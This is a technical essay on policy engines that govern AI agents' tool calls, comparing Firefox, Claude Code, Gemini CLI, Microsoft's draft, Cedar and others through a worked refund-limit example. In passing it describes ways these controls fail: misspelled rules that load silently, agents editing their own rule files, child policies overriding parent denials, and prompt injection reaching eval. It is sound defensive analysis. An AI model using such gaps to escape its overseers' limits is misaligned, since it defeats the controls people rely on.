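Mozilla's authorship guide has a checklist for new rules: a unique ID, a valid phase, correct match criteria, existing condition types, paths that resolve and valid JSON. The loader fully enforces only the JSON requirement. The guide describes validation as a development aid and not a security boundary, because the rules are trusted configuration. That reasoning holds for attackers, who can't supply rules, but trusted engineers can still make typing errors. Code could easily check tool names for such errors, because Smart Window's tools are listed in the same source tree. This check would have caught the guide's own sample rule for `search_history`.

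The guide also states that Firefox loads every policy file automatically at startup, but the loader in the spring source has a fixed list containing one file name. An engineer who followed the guide and put new rules in a second file, such as `inference-pipeline-policies.json`, would have to add its name to that list for the rules to load.

Firefox's tests partly make up for this. One loads the real file and requires the engine to deny an address that the user hasn't opened, so it would fail if a tool name in `block-unseen-links` were misspelled. A new rule isn't protected in this way until someone writes a test for it.

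If the loader rejects the policy file at startup, the safe choice is to run no tools. If it rejects an edit while the agent is running, it can keep using the last rules it accepted. Claude Code is more lenient. Anthropic explains that a person who starts a session with a broken settings file sees a dialog and can repair the file. A scripted run shows no dialog and continues without the file, unless the organization manages that file. A single trailing comma breaks the file, so an overnight job could run without any of the file's deny rules.

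### Who may change the rules

Mozilla ships its rules inside the browser and reviews every change, so only a few people have to be trusted. However, a new rule has to wait for a new build, and a cautious user can't tighten the policy. Mozilla's engine also has a preference, `browser.ml.security.enabled`, that can switch off every check. In a code comment, Mozilla describes it as a switch for development and emergencies and suggests limiting it to debug builds. The spring source had no such limit, so anyone who could change a user's preferences could turn off the rules, even if they couldn't edit them.

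A coding agent needs a different arrangement, because what counts as safe varies by company and project. Claude Code reads rules from several places. Administrators deploy managed settings across an organization, a team keeps a shared file in its project, and each developer has a personal file for all projects and another for the current one. Developers can also add rules on the command line for a single session. Claude Code combines the rules from all these sources, and no source can override another's denial.

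A layered policy can include rules written by someone the user doesn't know. Someone who downloads a stranger's project also downloads its rules, and a hostile project could include one that allows every shell command. Anthropic's Claude Code therefore ignores a project's allow rules until the user has seen them listed and agreed to trust the folder. It applies the project's deny rules immediately, since they can only restrict the agent.

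The agent may be able to write to these files. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines. In that mode, it can change the project's rules in the `.claude` folder without a prompt, and it reloads changed settings during the session. Rules that have to hold even if the agent edits these files belong in the managed settings, which an administrator can make the only source of permission rules.

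Gemini CLI protects administrators' rules through file permissions. On Linux and macOS, it ignores the standard system folder for these rules unless the root account owns it and no one else can write to it. This keeps an intruder from planting a rule that allows everything, but one wrong permission setting also disables all the administrator's deny rules. As of August 2026, Google's documentation warned that rules in a project's folder had no effect.

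Under Microsoft's draft, a policy file applies when the agent is acting in that file's folder or any folder below it. A file can set `inherit` to false, which excludes all the files above it. Anyone who can create a file in a subfolder, which may include a coding agent itself, can therefore turn off the organization's rules there.

### Where a rule's facts come from

Protecting the file achieves little if the agent can supply the facts that the rules check. The engine built by Yu and colleagues takes facts only from the results of real tool calls and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. If a web page causes the model to state that the user has approved a transfer, the statement has no effect. Each attempt to change something also uses up an approval, so if a payment fails, the user has to approve it again before the agent can retry.

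The engine still tests the arguments of the proposed call, since the tool will act on them, but any other fact in a rule must come from a source outside the model. User messages can be unreliable when the user has something to gain. A customer's message is good evidence that the customer wants a refund, but poor evidence of what the order cost. Tool results can also mix reliable and unreliable facts. The shop's software sets an order's total, but the customer may have written the delivery note in the same record, so a rule should refer to specific fields rather than the whole record.

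Each of Firefox's paths begins with `action` or `context`, so the file partly shows whether a value comes from the model or the host. A reviewer can see that a rule comparing `action.params.amount` with `action.params.order_total` only compares the model's output with itself, and a loader could reject such a rule. The labels are only as reliable as the host, which could copy a value from the model into the context by mistake. Where the host code shares a process with the agent, Microsoft's draft recommends that high-security systems evaluate the policy in a separate process or sign the context's fields.

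### The refund rule, loaded twice

Here is the manager's sentence as a complete policy file. It follows Firefox's format, with two version fields and a condition type called `sumAtMost` added for this example. The condition holds if all the listed values are non-negative numbers and their sum is no more than the limit.

```json
{
  "formatVersion": 1,
  "policyVersion": "2026-12-01",
  "description": "Limits on what the support agent may pay out",
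  "policies": [
    {
      "id": "refund-limit-per-order",
      "phase": "tool.execution",
      "enabled": true,
      "description": "The agent may refund up to 100 dollars per order",
      "match": {
        "action.type": "tool.call",
        "action.tool": "issue_refund"
      },
      "conditions": [
        {
          "type": "sumAtMost",
          "values": [
            "action.params.amount",
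            "context.refundedOnOrder"
          ],
          "limit": 100
        }
      ],
      "effect": "deny",
      "onDeny": {
        "code": "REFUND_OVER_LIMIT",
        "reason": "Refunds above 100 dollars need a member of staff"
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

A strict loader accepts the file because it has no duplicate keys or unknown fields, its condition type is recognized, and `issue_refund` exists and takes an `amount`. If the agent proposes a 10,000-dollar refund, the engine denies the call with the code `REFUND_OVER_LIMIT` because the sum exceeds the limit. A first refund of 60 dollars on an order goes through. A second would bring the total to 120, so the engine denies it, provided that the host has updated `refundedOnOrder` after the first. If the agent sends both calls at once and the host checks them against the same old total, both go through.

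Now suppose the author types one letter too many:

```json
"action.tool": "issue_refunds"
```

Firefox's validator would find nothing wrong, because the rule has a `match` field and the validator doesn't look inside it. The loader would report one policy loaded. When the agent proposed the 10,000-dollar refund, the evaluator would compare `issue_refund` with `issue_refunds`, skip the rule and allow the call. A strict loader stops before the agent handles its first customer, with a message like this:

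```text
support-policies.json, rule "refund-limit-per-order":
match "action.tool" names "issue_refunds", which is not a known tool.
Closest name: "issue_refund". Policy not loaded.
```

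## Combining the rules so that a denial always stands

The refund policy has only one rule, so no other rule can contradict it. As a shop adds rules, two of them will eventually conflict over the same call. One might allow small refunds while another blocks refunds to customers under investigation for fraud, and a small refund to such a customer matches both. The engine then needs a fixed method for combining the results into one decision. Firefox uses "first deny wins", under which a single denial is enough to deny the call.

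### The algorithm

Without its logging, the loop in Mozilla's evaluator comes down to this:

```text
decide(rules, action, context):
    for each rule in rules:
        if the rule denies (action, context):
            return DENY, with the rule's id, code and reason
    return ALLOW
```

The evaluator stops looping through the rules as soon as one denies the call. If all the conditions of an "allow" rule are met, the evaluator adds one to a counter and moves on to the next rule. The counter appears only in the note on the final decision, so an allow rule can never help a call get approved.

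The method also fits in a formula. Let `c` stand for a call together with its context, and let `d1(c)` mean that rule 1 denies it:

```text
deny(c)  =  d1(c) OR d2(c) OR ... OR dn(c)
```

The engine denies a call if any rule denies it. In Firefox, a rule denies a call when the rule is enabled, the call meets the rule's match criteria and at least one of the rule's conditions fails.

The loop and the formula always give the same result. If the loop returns a denial, it has found a rule that denies the call, so the formula is true. If it returns "allow", it has tested every rule without finding a denial, so the formula is false.

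### What the formula guarantees

The order of the rules can't change the decision, because an OR has the same value whatever the order of its terms. The order does determine which denial the engine reports. Suppose a customer under investigation asks for a $10,000 refund. If the refund limit comes first in the file, the model receives a message that refunds above $100 need a member of staff. If the fraud rule comes first, the model receives a message about the investigation and might mention it to the customer. The log also undercounts rules near the end of the file, because an earlier denial can end the loop before the engine reaches them.

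Rule order also affects how much work the engine does. It can stop at the first denial, but it has to check an allowed call against every rule. If it allows most calls, as it normally should, stopping early saves little. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, the production version of Cedar takes 7 microseconds on average to evaluate a test input. An engine whose conditions only compare values in memory can therefore check every rule with little delay and report all the denials together, so the model can fix them at once. Stopping early saves more when a condition has to query a database.

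Adding a deny rule can never permit a call that the engine would have denied without it. The new rule only adds a term to the OR:

```text
new deny(c)  =  old deny(c) OR d_new(c)
```

Adding a deny rule never reverses an existing denial, so a reviewer who sees that a change only adds deny rules knows that it opens no gap, although it may block legitimate calls. Edits and deletions need closer reading. For instance, adding a match criterion to a deny rule makes it apply to fewer calls and so lets more through.

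The same reasoning applies to rules from several files. Under "first deny wins", a merged policy allows exactly the calls that every file would allow by itself. A company therefore gets the same decision whether it checks a call against one merged file or against each file in turn.

These results hold for one decision with a given context. Over a whole session, adding a deny rule can cause a later call to be allowed. Suppose the agent tries to refund 60 dollars at night and another 60 dollars on the same order the next morning. The 100-dollar limit allows only the night refund. If the shop then adds a rule against refunds at night, the night refund fails, the order's refund total stays at zero and the morning refund succeeds. The shop pays out 60 dollars either way, but a tester who replayed the session under both policies would find that only the stricter one allows the morning refund.

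The proof about order also assumes that testing a rule changes nothing. If a rule uses up a one-time approval whenever the engine tests it, the rule's position matters, because an earlier denial would leave the approval unused.

A new denial also has to reach the engine before it can block anything. SecureAuth's *Access Policies* explains that the company's gateway, which checks agents' tool calls, compiles its rules when an agent connects, and an open session keeps the rules it started with. To make a new denial take effect during an incident, an administrator would have to end the agent's session. In Claude Code, by contrast, a rule that a user adds in the permissions dialog applies from the next tool call, according to Anthropic.

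### Exceptions go inside the deny rule

The drawback of first deny wins is that no allow rule can make an exception to a denial. In Firefox, trying to add an exception can even block more calls. Suppose an engineer wants Smart Window to read pages on `mozilla.org` that the user hasn't opened, and adds a rule that allows `get_page_content` on the condition that the address is on that site. The rule `block-unseen-links` still denies the unopened pages. And because Firefox's allow rules deny a call when a condition fails, the new rule also blocks every page on other sites, including pages the user has open.

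An exception has to go into the rule that denies. Suppose the shop's manager lets the agent refund up to 300 dollars if the goods arrived damaged. The first step is to exempt damaged goods from `refund-limit-per-order`. If that is a trigger rule, it becomes "deny if the total is over 100 and the goods did not arrive damaged". A requirement rule needs the opposite condition, with "or" in place of "and": "the total is at most 100 or the goods arrived damaged".

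This is awkward in Firefox's format, where every condition in the list has to hold. If the rule's author added "arrived damaged" as another condition, the engine would deny a 20-dollar refund on undamaged goods. The rule needs a condition type that accepts alternatives, here called `anyOf`. Another type, `isTrue`, tests a yes-or-no value. Like `sumAtMost`, both are invented for the example.

```json
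"conditions": [
  {
    "type": "anyOf",
    "conditions": [
      {
        "type": "sumAtMost",
        "values": [
          "action.params.amount",
          "context.refundedOnOrder"
        ],
        "limit": 100
      },
      {
        "type": "isTrue",
        "value": "context.arrivedDamaged"
      }
    ]
  }
]
```

Damaged goods now have no refund limit, so a second deny rule, `refund-ceiling`, requires every order's total to be at most 300. A 250-dollar refund for a damaged lamp passes both rules. The same refund for an undamaged lamp fails the 100-dollar limit. A 10,000-dollar refund fails the ceiling whether or not the lamp is damaged, because an exception inside one deny rule applies only to that rule.

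Without `anyOf`, the author could write one rule for orders with the status "damaged" and another for orders with the status "normal". The host would have to copy the status into the action, because Firefox's match criteria can't read the context. But if the shop later introduced the status "partly damaged", neither rule would apply and those refunds would have no limit.

Cedar has an `unless` clause for exceptions. Shah's example in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* lets administrators create and delete certain pages unless they are also on a blacklist. The same clause can add an exception to a prohibition.

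Only someone who can edit the deny rule can grant an exception. Microsoft accepted this restriction for the folder-based policies in its toolkit. Microsoft's design record, *ADR 0014* (2026), explains that a team with a legitimate need has to get the organization to change its rule. The restriction is harder to work with when the rule format doesn't support exceptions. In Claude Code, a deny rule for `Bash(aws *)` blocks every command that begins with `aws`. Anthropic notes that `aws s3 ls` stays blocked even if another rule specifically allows it. To make it available, the administrator has to replace the broad denial with narrower ones.

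### One refund under five methods

Other engines combine rules differently, and the same rules can produce the opposite decision. Suppose the support agent proposes a 60-dollar refund in December to a customer whose account is under fraud review. Three rules apply to the call, in this order:

| Position | Rule | Effect | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `small-refunds`: refunds up to 100 dollars | Allow | 10 |
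| 2 | `fraud-review`: refunds to accounts under review | Deny | 50 |
| 3 | `holiday-refunds`: all refunds in December | Allow | 100 |

SecureAuth's gateway checks its rules from the top of the list and applies the first one that matches, whether it allows or denies. By default, Microsoft's draft applies the matching rule with the highest priority. The TypeScript library ai-tool-guard collects every matching rule and applies the strictest result. Claude Code checks all deny rules, then all rules that require asking the user, then all allow rules, and stops at the first match.

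| Engine | Method | Decision | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's Firefox | First deny wins | Deny | `fraud-review` |
| SecureAuth | First match wins | Allow | `small-refunds` |
| Microsoft's draft | Highest priority wins | Allow | `holiday-refunds` |
| ai-tool-guard | Strictest match wins | Deny | `fraud-review` |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | Deny | `fraud-review` |

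The table compares only the methods, because not every engine can express these conditions in its own format. For example, Claude Code's parameter rules match exact values or wildcard patterns, so they can't test whether an amount is under 100.

Moving `fraud-review` to the top of SecureAuth's list would reverse the decision, as would giving it a priority above 100 in Microsoft's draft. The other three engines deny the refund regardless of position or priority.

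The "strictest match wins" rule extends the OR to more than two outcomes. If "allow" counts as 0, "require approval" as 1 and "deny" as 2, the decision is the largest number among the matching rules, regardless of their order. Priorities in ai-tool-guard therefore affect only the order of evaluation. One of its sample rules, with priority 200, requires approval for every tool after three failures in a session. Another, with priority 100, denies all tools with "delete" in their names. A deletion stays blocked after the third failure because the denial is stricter. In an engine where the highest priority wins, the approval rule would override the denial, and an agent that kept failing could get a deletion approved.

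Claude Code's method gives the same order of strictness, so an ask rule prompts the user even if a more specific allow rule matches the same call. Its denials have one built-in exception. A rule that denies a tool by its bare name normally removes the tool from the model's view, but it cannot remove `EndConversation` while any other tool remains.

All these methods give the same result if the rules are in the right order. If every denial is listed above every allow, a call that matches any denial will match a denial first, so "first match wins" is equivalent to "first deny wins", provided both engines treat unmatched calls alike. Likewise, "highest priority wins" is safe if every denial has a higher priority than every allow. Claude Code's engine maintains this order itself, while in SecureAuth's product and Microsoft's draft, the people who write the rules have to maintain it.

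### When an ordered list works better

Network firewalls have long used ordered lists, which make exceptions easy. An author puts the exception above the general rule, and both rules stay simple. One of SecureAuth's patterns for GitHub has three lines: Claude Code may use every tool, all other agents may list issues and pull requests, and nobody may do anything else. A reader can go down the list and stop at the first line that fits.

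Under first deny wins, the same policy becomes a single rule that denies GitHub calls unless the agent is Claude Code or the tool is one of the two listing tools. That rule is still readable, but it wouldn't be with twenty exceptions. An ordered list also makes it possible to remove one exception without changing the general denial.

The drawback is that a new rule can now override a denial, depending on its position in the list. SecureAuth's editor reduces this risk by placing new deny rules at the top, where they can only narrow access, and other new rules at the bottom, where they can't override an existing denial. Someone would have had to move `fraud-review` down, or `small-refunds` up, to produce the list in the refund example. A preview beside the editor also warns when an allow would override a deny.

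However, these placements are wrong for policies that depend on exceptions. To let agents read from a server but not write to it, the author must put the allow rules for reading above a rule that denies everything on that server. The editor would put the denial on top, which would block the reads, so SecureAuth tells authors to change the position by hand.

Many exceptions become unnecessary if the engine denies calls that no rule covers. In Cedar, two permissions would express the GitHub policy, one for Claude Code and one for listing issues and pull requests. Everything else stays blocked without a prohibition, and the order of the permissions makes no difference. The policy author can then reserve prohibitions for cases that should have few exceptions or none, such as refunds to accounts under fraud review.

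An ordered list suits a policy with one owner who can see the whole list and needs many exceptions. When a security team and several product teams write rules separately, a first-deny-wins policy is better, because the security team can know that its denials hold without inspecting every other team's rules.

### From XACML to Cedar's proofs

The standards body OASIS published XACML, an XML-based language for access rules, in 2003. Each XACML policy specifies how to combine its rules. Under "deny-overrides", one denial overrides any number of permissions. Other options include "permit-overrides", which does the reverse, and "first-applicable", the method SecureAuth uses. Microsoft's decision record cites deny-overrides as a model for how it treats denials.

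AWS applies the same principle to its cloud accounts. If no rule allows a request, AWS blocks it. This is an "implicit deny", and an administrator can lift it by adding a permission. If a rule specifically denies the request, that is an "explicit deny", which no permission can lift. AWS also lets an organization set limits for all its accounts. *Proposal* (Siddique, 2026) describes the effect of these limits as an intersection, because an account can use only the permissions that every level above it allows. Merging files under the "first deny wins" rule has the same result.

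Cedar states the principle in a form that a computer can check. Its authorizer, the component that makes the final decision, collects all the `forbid` rules that a request satisfies and all the `permit` rules that it satisfies. The decision is then:

```text
allow(c)  =  (no satisfied forbid) AND (at least one satisfied permit)
```

For example, AWS describes a document service in which owners may do anything with their own files, but a `forbid` rule prevents anyone from editing files in the trash. When an owner tries to edit a file in the trash, both rules apply, and the authorizer denies the request.

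While working at AWS, Shah modeled the authorizer in the proof language Lean and proved four theorems:

- If a request satisfies any `forbid` rule, the authorizer denies it.
- The authorizer allows a request only if it satisfies at least one `permit` rule.
- If no rule explicitly permits a request, the authorizer denies it.
- Neither the order of the rules nor duplicates change the result.

The theorem about `forbid` rules follows almost directly from the formula, because a satisfied `forbid` makes the first half false, which makes the AND false. The Lean proof assumes that a satisfied `forbid` exists, substitutes the authorizer's definition and simplifies. A rule for combining decisions can be simple enough to prove correct with little work. AWS needed 347 lines for all its proofs about the authorizer and the expression evaluator, while the proofs for Cedar's validator, which checks rules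 for type errors, took 4,686.

Cedar also reports more than Firefox's loop does. When a `forbid` blocks a request, the response lists every satisfied `forbid`, so the order of the rules doesn't affect the explanation. When the authorizer denies a request because nothing permits it, the list is empty, so an application can tell a missing permission from a prohibition.

The theorems apply to the Lean model, and AWS separately tests that the production code behaves the same way. The theorems also cover only satisfied rules. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine ignores a rule that causes an error, so a `forbid` rule that causes one does not block the request.

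### How an allow can win in Microsoft's draft

One of the principles in Microsoft's draft of May 2026 is that "A deny from any source blocks the action", but the draft's evaluation procedure contradicts it. The engine merges the rules from all applicable folders, sorts them by priority and stops at the first match, so an allow rule overrides a deny rule with a lower priority.

The draft protects a parent folder's denials only against rules with the same name. In its example, an organization's root file has a rule called `no-delete` that denies the tool `delete_resource` with priority 200. A development team's file has an allow rule, also called `no-delete`, with priority 300 and a flag to override the parent. The engine must drop the team's rule, so deletion stays blocked.

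Suppose the team calls its rule `dev-delete` instead and leaves out the override flag. The draft tells the engine to keep rules with unique names, so the merged list looks like this:

| Rule | Tool | Effect | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dev-delete` | `delete_resource` | Allow | 300 |
| `no-delete` | `delete_resource` | Deny | 200 |

The engine reaches `dev-delete` first and allows the deletion. The same thing could happen by accident if a broad rule allowing all the usual development tools had a high enough priority.

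Microsoft wanted to prevent this outcome. It explained in its April 2026 decision record that, without protection, a team could override an organization's denial with a higher-priority rule. In a proposal written later that month, Siddique adopted the principle that a parent's denial overrides a child's allow, but his sample code kept both rules and sorted them by priority. A child's allow could therefore still win, even if it had the same name as the parent's denial. The May draft fixed the same-name case by dropping the child's rule.

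A new deny rule can also have no effect. Siddique's sample organization has a priority 50 rule that matches every tool call and applies the action "audit", which permits the call and logs it. If a team adds a deny rule without setting a priority, it defaults to 0, so the engine reaches the audit rule first and lets the call through.

When an allow rule and a deny rule have equal priority, the draft doesn't specify which comes first. The draft covers implementations in five programming languages, whose standard sorting functions don't all preserve the original order of equal items. Two implementations could therefore make opposite decisions from the same file.

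The draft offers four strategies for resolving conflicts between rules. Under "deny overrides", any denial wins, so in the draft's example a denial with priority 10 beats an allow with priority 50. "Allow overrides" does the opposite, "most specific wins" prefers rules for a single agent to general ones, and "priority first match" is the default. But the evaluation procedure stops at the first matching rule, so the engine never finds the second rule in a conflict. For "deny overrides" to work across the merged list, an implementer has to collect all the matches before applying it.

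Microsoft's *Tutorial 35* explicitly selects this strategy when it creates an engine, and says that no team can weaken the organization's rules. It tests this claim with an allow rule that again has the same name as the denial. The last step protects a function with a different call, `govern()`, and doesn't choose a strategy, so anyone copying that code should check which one applies.

Inheritance leaves other ways around a parent's restrictions. A file can exclude all the files above it. Siddique's proposal intentionally includes such a case, a sandbox folder that permits shell commands although the organization's root file denies them. The default decision also comes from the file closest to the action. If the root file denies by default but a subfolder's file sets no default, the subfolder's calls fall under the draft's own default, which is to allow.

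### What changed in later versions

Version 4.0.0 of Microsoft's .NET package still lists the same four strategies. Microsoft adopted a different policy format, the Agent Control Specification, for the toolkit's next major version. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* explains that the new engine applies one policy at each checkpoint, such as the moment before a tool runs. A separate step merges the folders' rules before they reach the engine, so that step now determines whether a parent folder's denial still applies.

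The Python package for the merge step had an alpha release on June 2, 2026, according to the Python Package Index (PyPI, 2026). Microsoft's *agt-policies* lists a stronger guarantee among the package's security properties: a child's allow can't cancel a parent's denial if their conditions overlap. The guarantee covers `dev-delete` because both rules match the same tool and their names no longer matter.

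In theory, the guarantee resolves the contradiction for rules that reach the merge. But a file that can still exclude its parents can keep their denials out of the merge. Overlaps between rules are easy to detect in advance when both rules use exact tool names, but much harder when both use complex text patterns. An engine can avoid this problem by testing each call against all the denials before it considers any allow.

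Under GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a project's rule for a tool replaces its group's rule but must be at least as strict. A project can therefore change "ask" to "deny", but not "deny" to "ask".

A team can use two rules to test whether a denial always stands in its installed version of Microsoft's toolkit. The first rule, in the root file, denies a harmless test tool. The second, in a subfolder's file, allows the same tool and has a new name and a higher priority. If the tool runs in that subfolder, a higher-priority rule can override the organization's denials.

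## Evaluating conditions without running code from the policy

Before an engine can combine its rules, it has to work out whether each rule's conditions hold. The refund limit, for example, needs a test that the amount is at most 100. The quickest way to support such tests is to write them in the policy as JavaScript:

```json
"condition": "action.params.amount <= 100"
```

The engine can pass this string to `eval`, a built-in function, also found in Python, that runs text as code. That one line of engine code gives rule authors arithmetic, text functions and the rest of the language, but it also means that text in the policy file runs as part of the program.

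### What a condition can do inside `eval`

Code that runs through `eval` can do anything the engine can do. If the shop's engine can read customer records and call the payment service, so can a condition. In Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, the condition `process.exit()` would shut the engine down. An employee who was only supposed to adjust refund limits could run any code on the shop's server, and so could an attacker who got access to the policy file.

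Honest authors can do damage too. Suppose someone wants to require that an account's status is normal, but types one equals sign instead of three:

```json
"condition": "context.accountStatus = 'normal'"
```

In JavaScript, a single equals sign assigns a value, so the condition sets the status to "normal". The engine treats that non-empty string as true, and every account passes. Any later rule that reads the status, such as `fraud-review`, gets the altered value and also lets the refund through.

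The risk is greater if the string includes text from the model. This happened in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents. According to Rankiteo's *Microsoft*, a summary of Microsoft's account of the flaw, the default filter for one kind of search inserted text into a line of Python and ran the result with `eval`. An attacker who could reach the model through prompt injection could run code on the host computer without editing a policy or a filter, because the framework put the attacker's text into the code.

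### Why filtering the string is a weak repair

Semantic Kernel checked the code against a list of forbidden operations before running it, but attackers could get past the check by writing those operations in ways the list didn't cover. The fix described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* includes blocking dangerous attribute names, which is another list of forbidden items. The entry also suggests avoiding this type of search store in production.

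Such a list has to cover every route to a dangerous function, and flexible languages like JavaScript and Python have many. n8n, a workflow automation tool, tries to confine its users' expressions to a sandbox. After a flaw in 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25049* (2026) reported further exploits on February 4, GitLab's *CVE-2026-27577* (2026) reported more on February 25, and GitLab's *GHSA-gv7g-jm28-cr3m* (2026) reported another on July 22. The exploits in all three reports let someone with permission to edit workflows run system commands on the computer hosting n8n. Corgea's *n8n* suggests switching to the newer expression engine as a stopgap for a flaw in the older one, but warns that this doesn't eliminate the risk.

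Evaluators designed to be safe can have the same problem. The JavaScript library jsonpath-plus, which picks values out of JSON data, evaluates expressions by default in a mode called "safe". NVD's *CVE-2025-1302 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that attackers could run code through that mode because of an incomplete fix for a 2024 flaw. Several attempts to fix that flaw had already failed, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Jsonpath-Plus package*.

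The expr-eval library evaluates mathematical formulas. NVD's *CVE-2025-12735* (2025) reports that an attacker could run code by passing the library a crafted object as the formula's data. An engine that uses such a library therefore has to control the data as well as the formula.

These advisories cover only software in which someone found a flaw, so they can't show how common the problem is. But the repeated fixes to n8n and jsonpath-plus are good evidence that it's hard to make a powerful expression language safe after it's been built.

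### A fixed list of operators

A safer engine never treats any part of the policy as code. Each condition names a test already built into the engine and supplies the settings for it. Mozilla's evaluator uses a `switch` statement to compare the condition's `type` with four known names, then calls the matching function. If someone writes `process.exit()` as the type, the evaluator only compares that text with the four names, finds no match and returns false, so the rule denies the call.

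Firefox's four condition types work as follows:

- `equals` compares the value at a path with a fixed value in the rule. It can't compare two fields with each other. It can't test lists either, because JavaScript considers two separate lists different even if they have the same contents. A rule that expected the list `["a", "b"]` would deny every call.
- `matches` converts the value at a path to text and tests it against a pattern.
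- `noPatternInParams` converts all the call's parameters to JSON text and holds if a pattern doesn't occur in it.
- `allUrlsIn` calls the ledger's `lookup` function for each address. If a rule mistakenly took its ledger from the model's arguments, the condition would fail for any address, because data parsed from JSON can't contain functions.

To add a fifth type, an engineer writes a function and adds a case to the `switch`. The example in Mozilla's guide puts this code in a class, but the source uses plain functions, so the example needs adapting. The guide also advises against side effects in conditions: testing a condition shouldn't change anything else.

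In Microsoft's draft, a condition always has three parts: a field, one of nine operators and a value. The table compares the two lists.

| What the condition tests | Firefox | Microsoft's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | `equals` | `eq`, `ne` |
| Size | None | `gt`, `gte`, `lt`, `lte` |
| Membership | `allUrlsIn` | `in`, `contains` |
| Text patterns | `matches`, `noPatternInParams` | `matches` |

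The operator `ne` means "not equal", `gt` means "greater than" and `gte` means "greater than or equal to". `in` requires the value from the call to be in a list in the rule, and `contains` requires it to contain the value in the rule. The draft's example of `contains` looks for "password" in a call's arguments. But the arguments are an object, and the draft doesn't specify whether to search its field names, their values or both, so implementations in different languages could give different answers.

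Neither list can handle both of the main examples so far. Firefox can't compare amounts of money, and Microsoft's draft can't express `block-unseen-links` directly, because `in` accepts only a list fixed in the policy and the ledger changes between requests. The host could look up the addresses and add the result to the context as a field such as `all_urls_seen`, which the rule could test with `eq`. This works for almost any missing operator, but it moves part of the rule into the host's code, where someone reading the policy can't see it.

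Each rule in Microsoft's draft also has only one condition, so a single rule can't test both that the tool is `issue_refund` and that the amount is over 100. A policy author could use two rules, since by default the matching rule with the highest priority decides. The higher-priority rule would allow every call to a tool other than `issue_refund`, and the lower-priority rule would deny amounts over 100. But the higher-priority rule would then allow every email and deletion, even if a lower-priority rule denied them. Operators for "and", "or" and "not" make this workaround unnecessary.

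### Looking up a path

A condition can refer to values in the call with a path such as `action.urls`. Mozilla's evaluator splits the path at the dots, starts from the action or the context, and reads one field at a time. This takes only a few lines of code, so it doesn't require a library like jsonpath-plus. A dotted path can't reach a field whose name contains a dot, but an engine that has to support such names can store the path as a list, such as `["action", "params", "order.id"]`.

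In JavaScript, ordinary objects inherit several fields from a shared parent object, so `action.params.constructor` has a value even if the model sent no argument with that name. Mozilla's lookup accepts inherited fields, but this matters little in Firefox because Mozilla reviews the rules that contain the paths.

It matters more when the field name comes from a user. Suppose the shop stores the customers who qualify for larger refunds as an object:

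```json
{ "alice": true, "bob": true }
```

If the engine checks a customer with `trusted[username]`, anyone who registers the username `constructor` passes the check. The lookup returns an inherited function, which JavaScript treats as true.

An attacker may also be able to use a flaw elsewhere in the program to add fields to the shared parent, an attack known as prototype pollution. If the attacker adds `arrivedDamaged` with the value true, every order without its own `arrivedDamaged` field appears to have arrived damaged.

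To prevent both problems, the lookup can call `Object.hasOwn` before each step and read only fields that belong to the object itself. Firefox's rule would still work with this check, because the orchestrator puts `linkLedger` directly in the context. Python dictionaries have no inherited keys, but a Python lookup that uses `getattr` on ordinary objects can reach their methods and internal attributes. The lookup should also never call a function it finds.

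### Comparing values without converting them

JavaScript's `==` operator converts values before comparing them, so the number 0 equals an empty string, while `===` compares values without converting them. Mozilla's `equals` condition uses `===`, so it treats the number 100 and the text "100" as different. Its `matches` condition does convert values, so it can't distinguish the text "viewport" from a list with "viewport" as its only item.

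Conversion is risky because the engine and the tool may convert the same value differently. Suppose a trigger rule denies refunds over 100 dollars and the model sends the amount as the text "10,000". JavaScript converts this text to `NaN` ("not a number") because it contains a comma. Any size comparison with `NaN` is false, so the rule doesn't deny the call. If the refund tool removes the comma before it reads the number, the customer gets 10,000 dollars.

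A requirement rule would block that refund, because "at most 100" is also false for `NaN`. But it would allow an amount of `null`, JSON's value for "nothing", because JavaScript converts `null` to 0, which is at most 100. If the refund tool treats a null amount as a request for a full refund, the customer gets the whole price back.

Sums can also go wrong. JavaScript joins text with `+`, so adding the number 60 and the text "20" gives "6020".

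Microsoft's draft forbids implicit conversion for every operator except `matches`, but it leaves the result of a type mismatch up to each implementation, as long as the program doesn't crash. If an amount of 10,000 arrives as text, one implementation could treat "greater than 100" as false, while another denies the call. An operator for amounts should accept only finite numbers and treat anything else as an error. The host can also catch most wrong types before calling the engine by checking each call against the tool's argument schema.

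### A small evaluator

The following evaluator has five condition types. Three of them act on other conditions: `allOf` means "and", `anyOf` means "or", and `not` reverses a result. The argument `input` is an object with two fields, `action` and `context`.

```js
function holds(cond, input) {
  switch (cond.type) {
    case "allOf":
      return cond.conditions.every(c => holds(c, input));
    case "anyOf":
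      return cond.conditions.some(c => holds(c, input));
    case "not":
      return !holds(cond.condition, input);
    case "equals":
      return read(cond.actual, input) === cond.expected;
    case "sumAtMost": {
      let sum = 0;
      for (const path of cond.values) {
        const n = read(path, input);
        if (!Number.isFinite(n) || n < 0) {
          throw new Error(`Not a valid amount: ${path}`);
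        }
        sum += n;
      }
      return sum <= cond.limit;
    }
    default:
      throw new Error(`Unknown type: ${cond.type}`);
  }
}

function read(path, input) {
  let value = input;
  for (const key of path.split(".")) {
    if (value === null || typeof value !== "object" ||
        !Object.hasOwn(value, key)) {
      throw new Error(`No value at ${path}`);
    }
    value = value[key];
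  }
  return value;
}
```

Suppose the manager permits refunds of up to 100 dollars per order, and larger ones if the goods arrived damaged and the account isn't under review. As a condition in a requirement rule, this becomes:

```json
{
  "type": "anyOf",
  "conditions": [
    {
      "type": "sumAtMost",
      "values": [
        "action.params.amount",
        "context.refundedOnOrder"
      ],
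      "limit": 100
    },
    {
      "type": "allOf",
      "conditions": [
        {
          "type": "equals",
          "actual": "context.arrivedDamaged",
          "expected": true
        },
        {
          "type": "not",
          "condition": {
            "type": "equals",
            "actual": "context.accountStatus",
            "expected": "under review"
          }
        }
      ]
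    }
  ]
}
```

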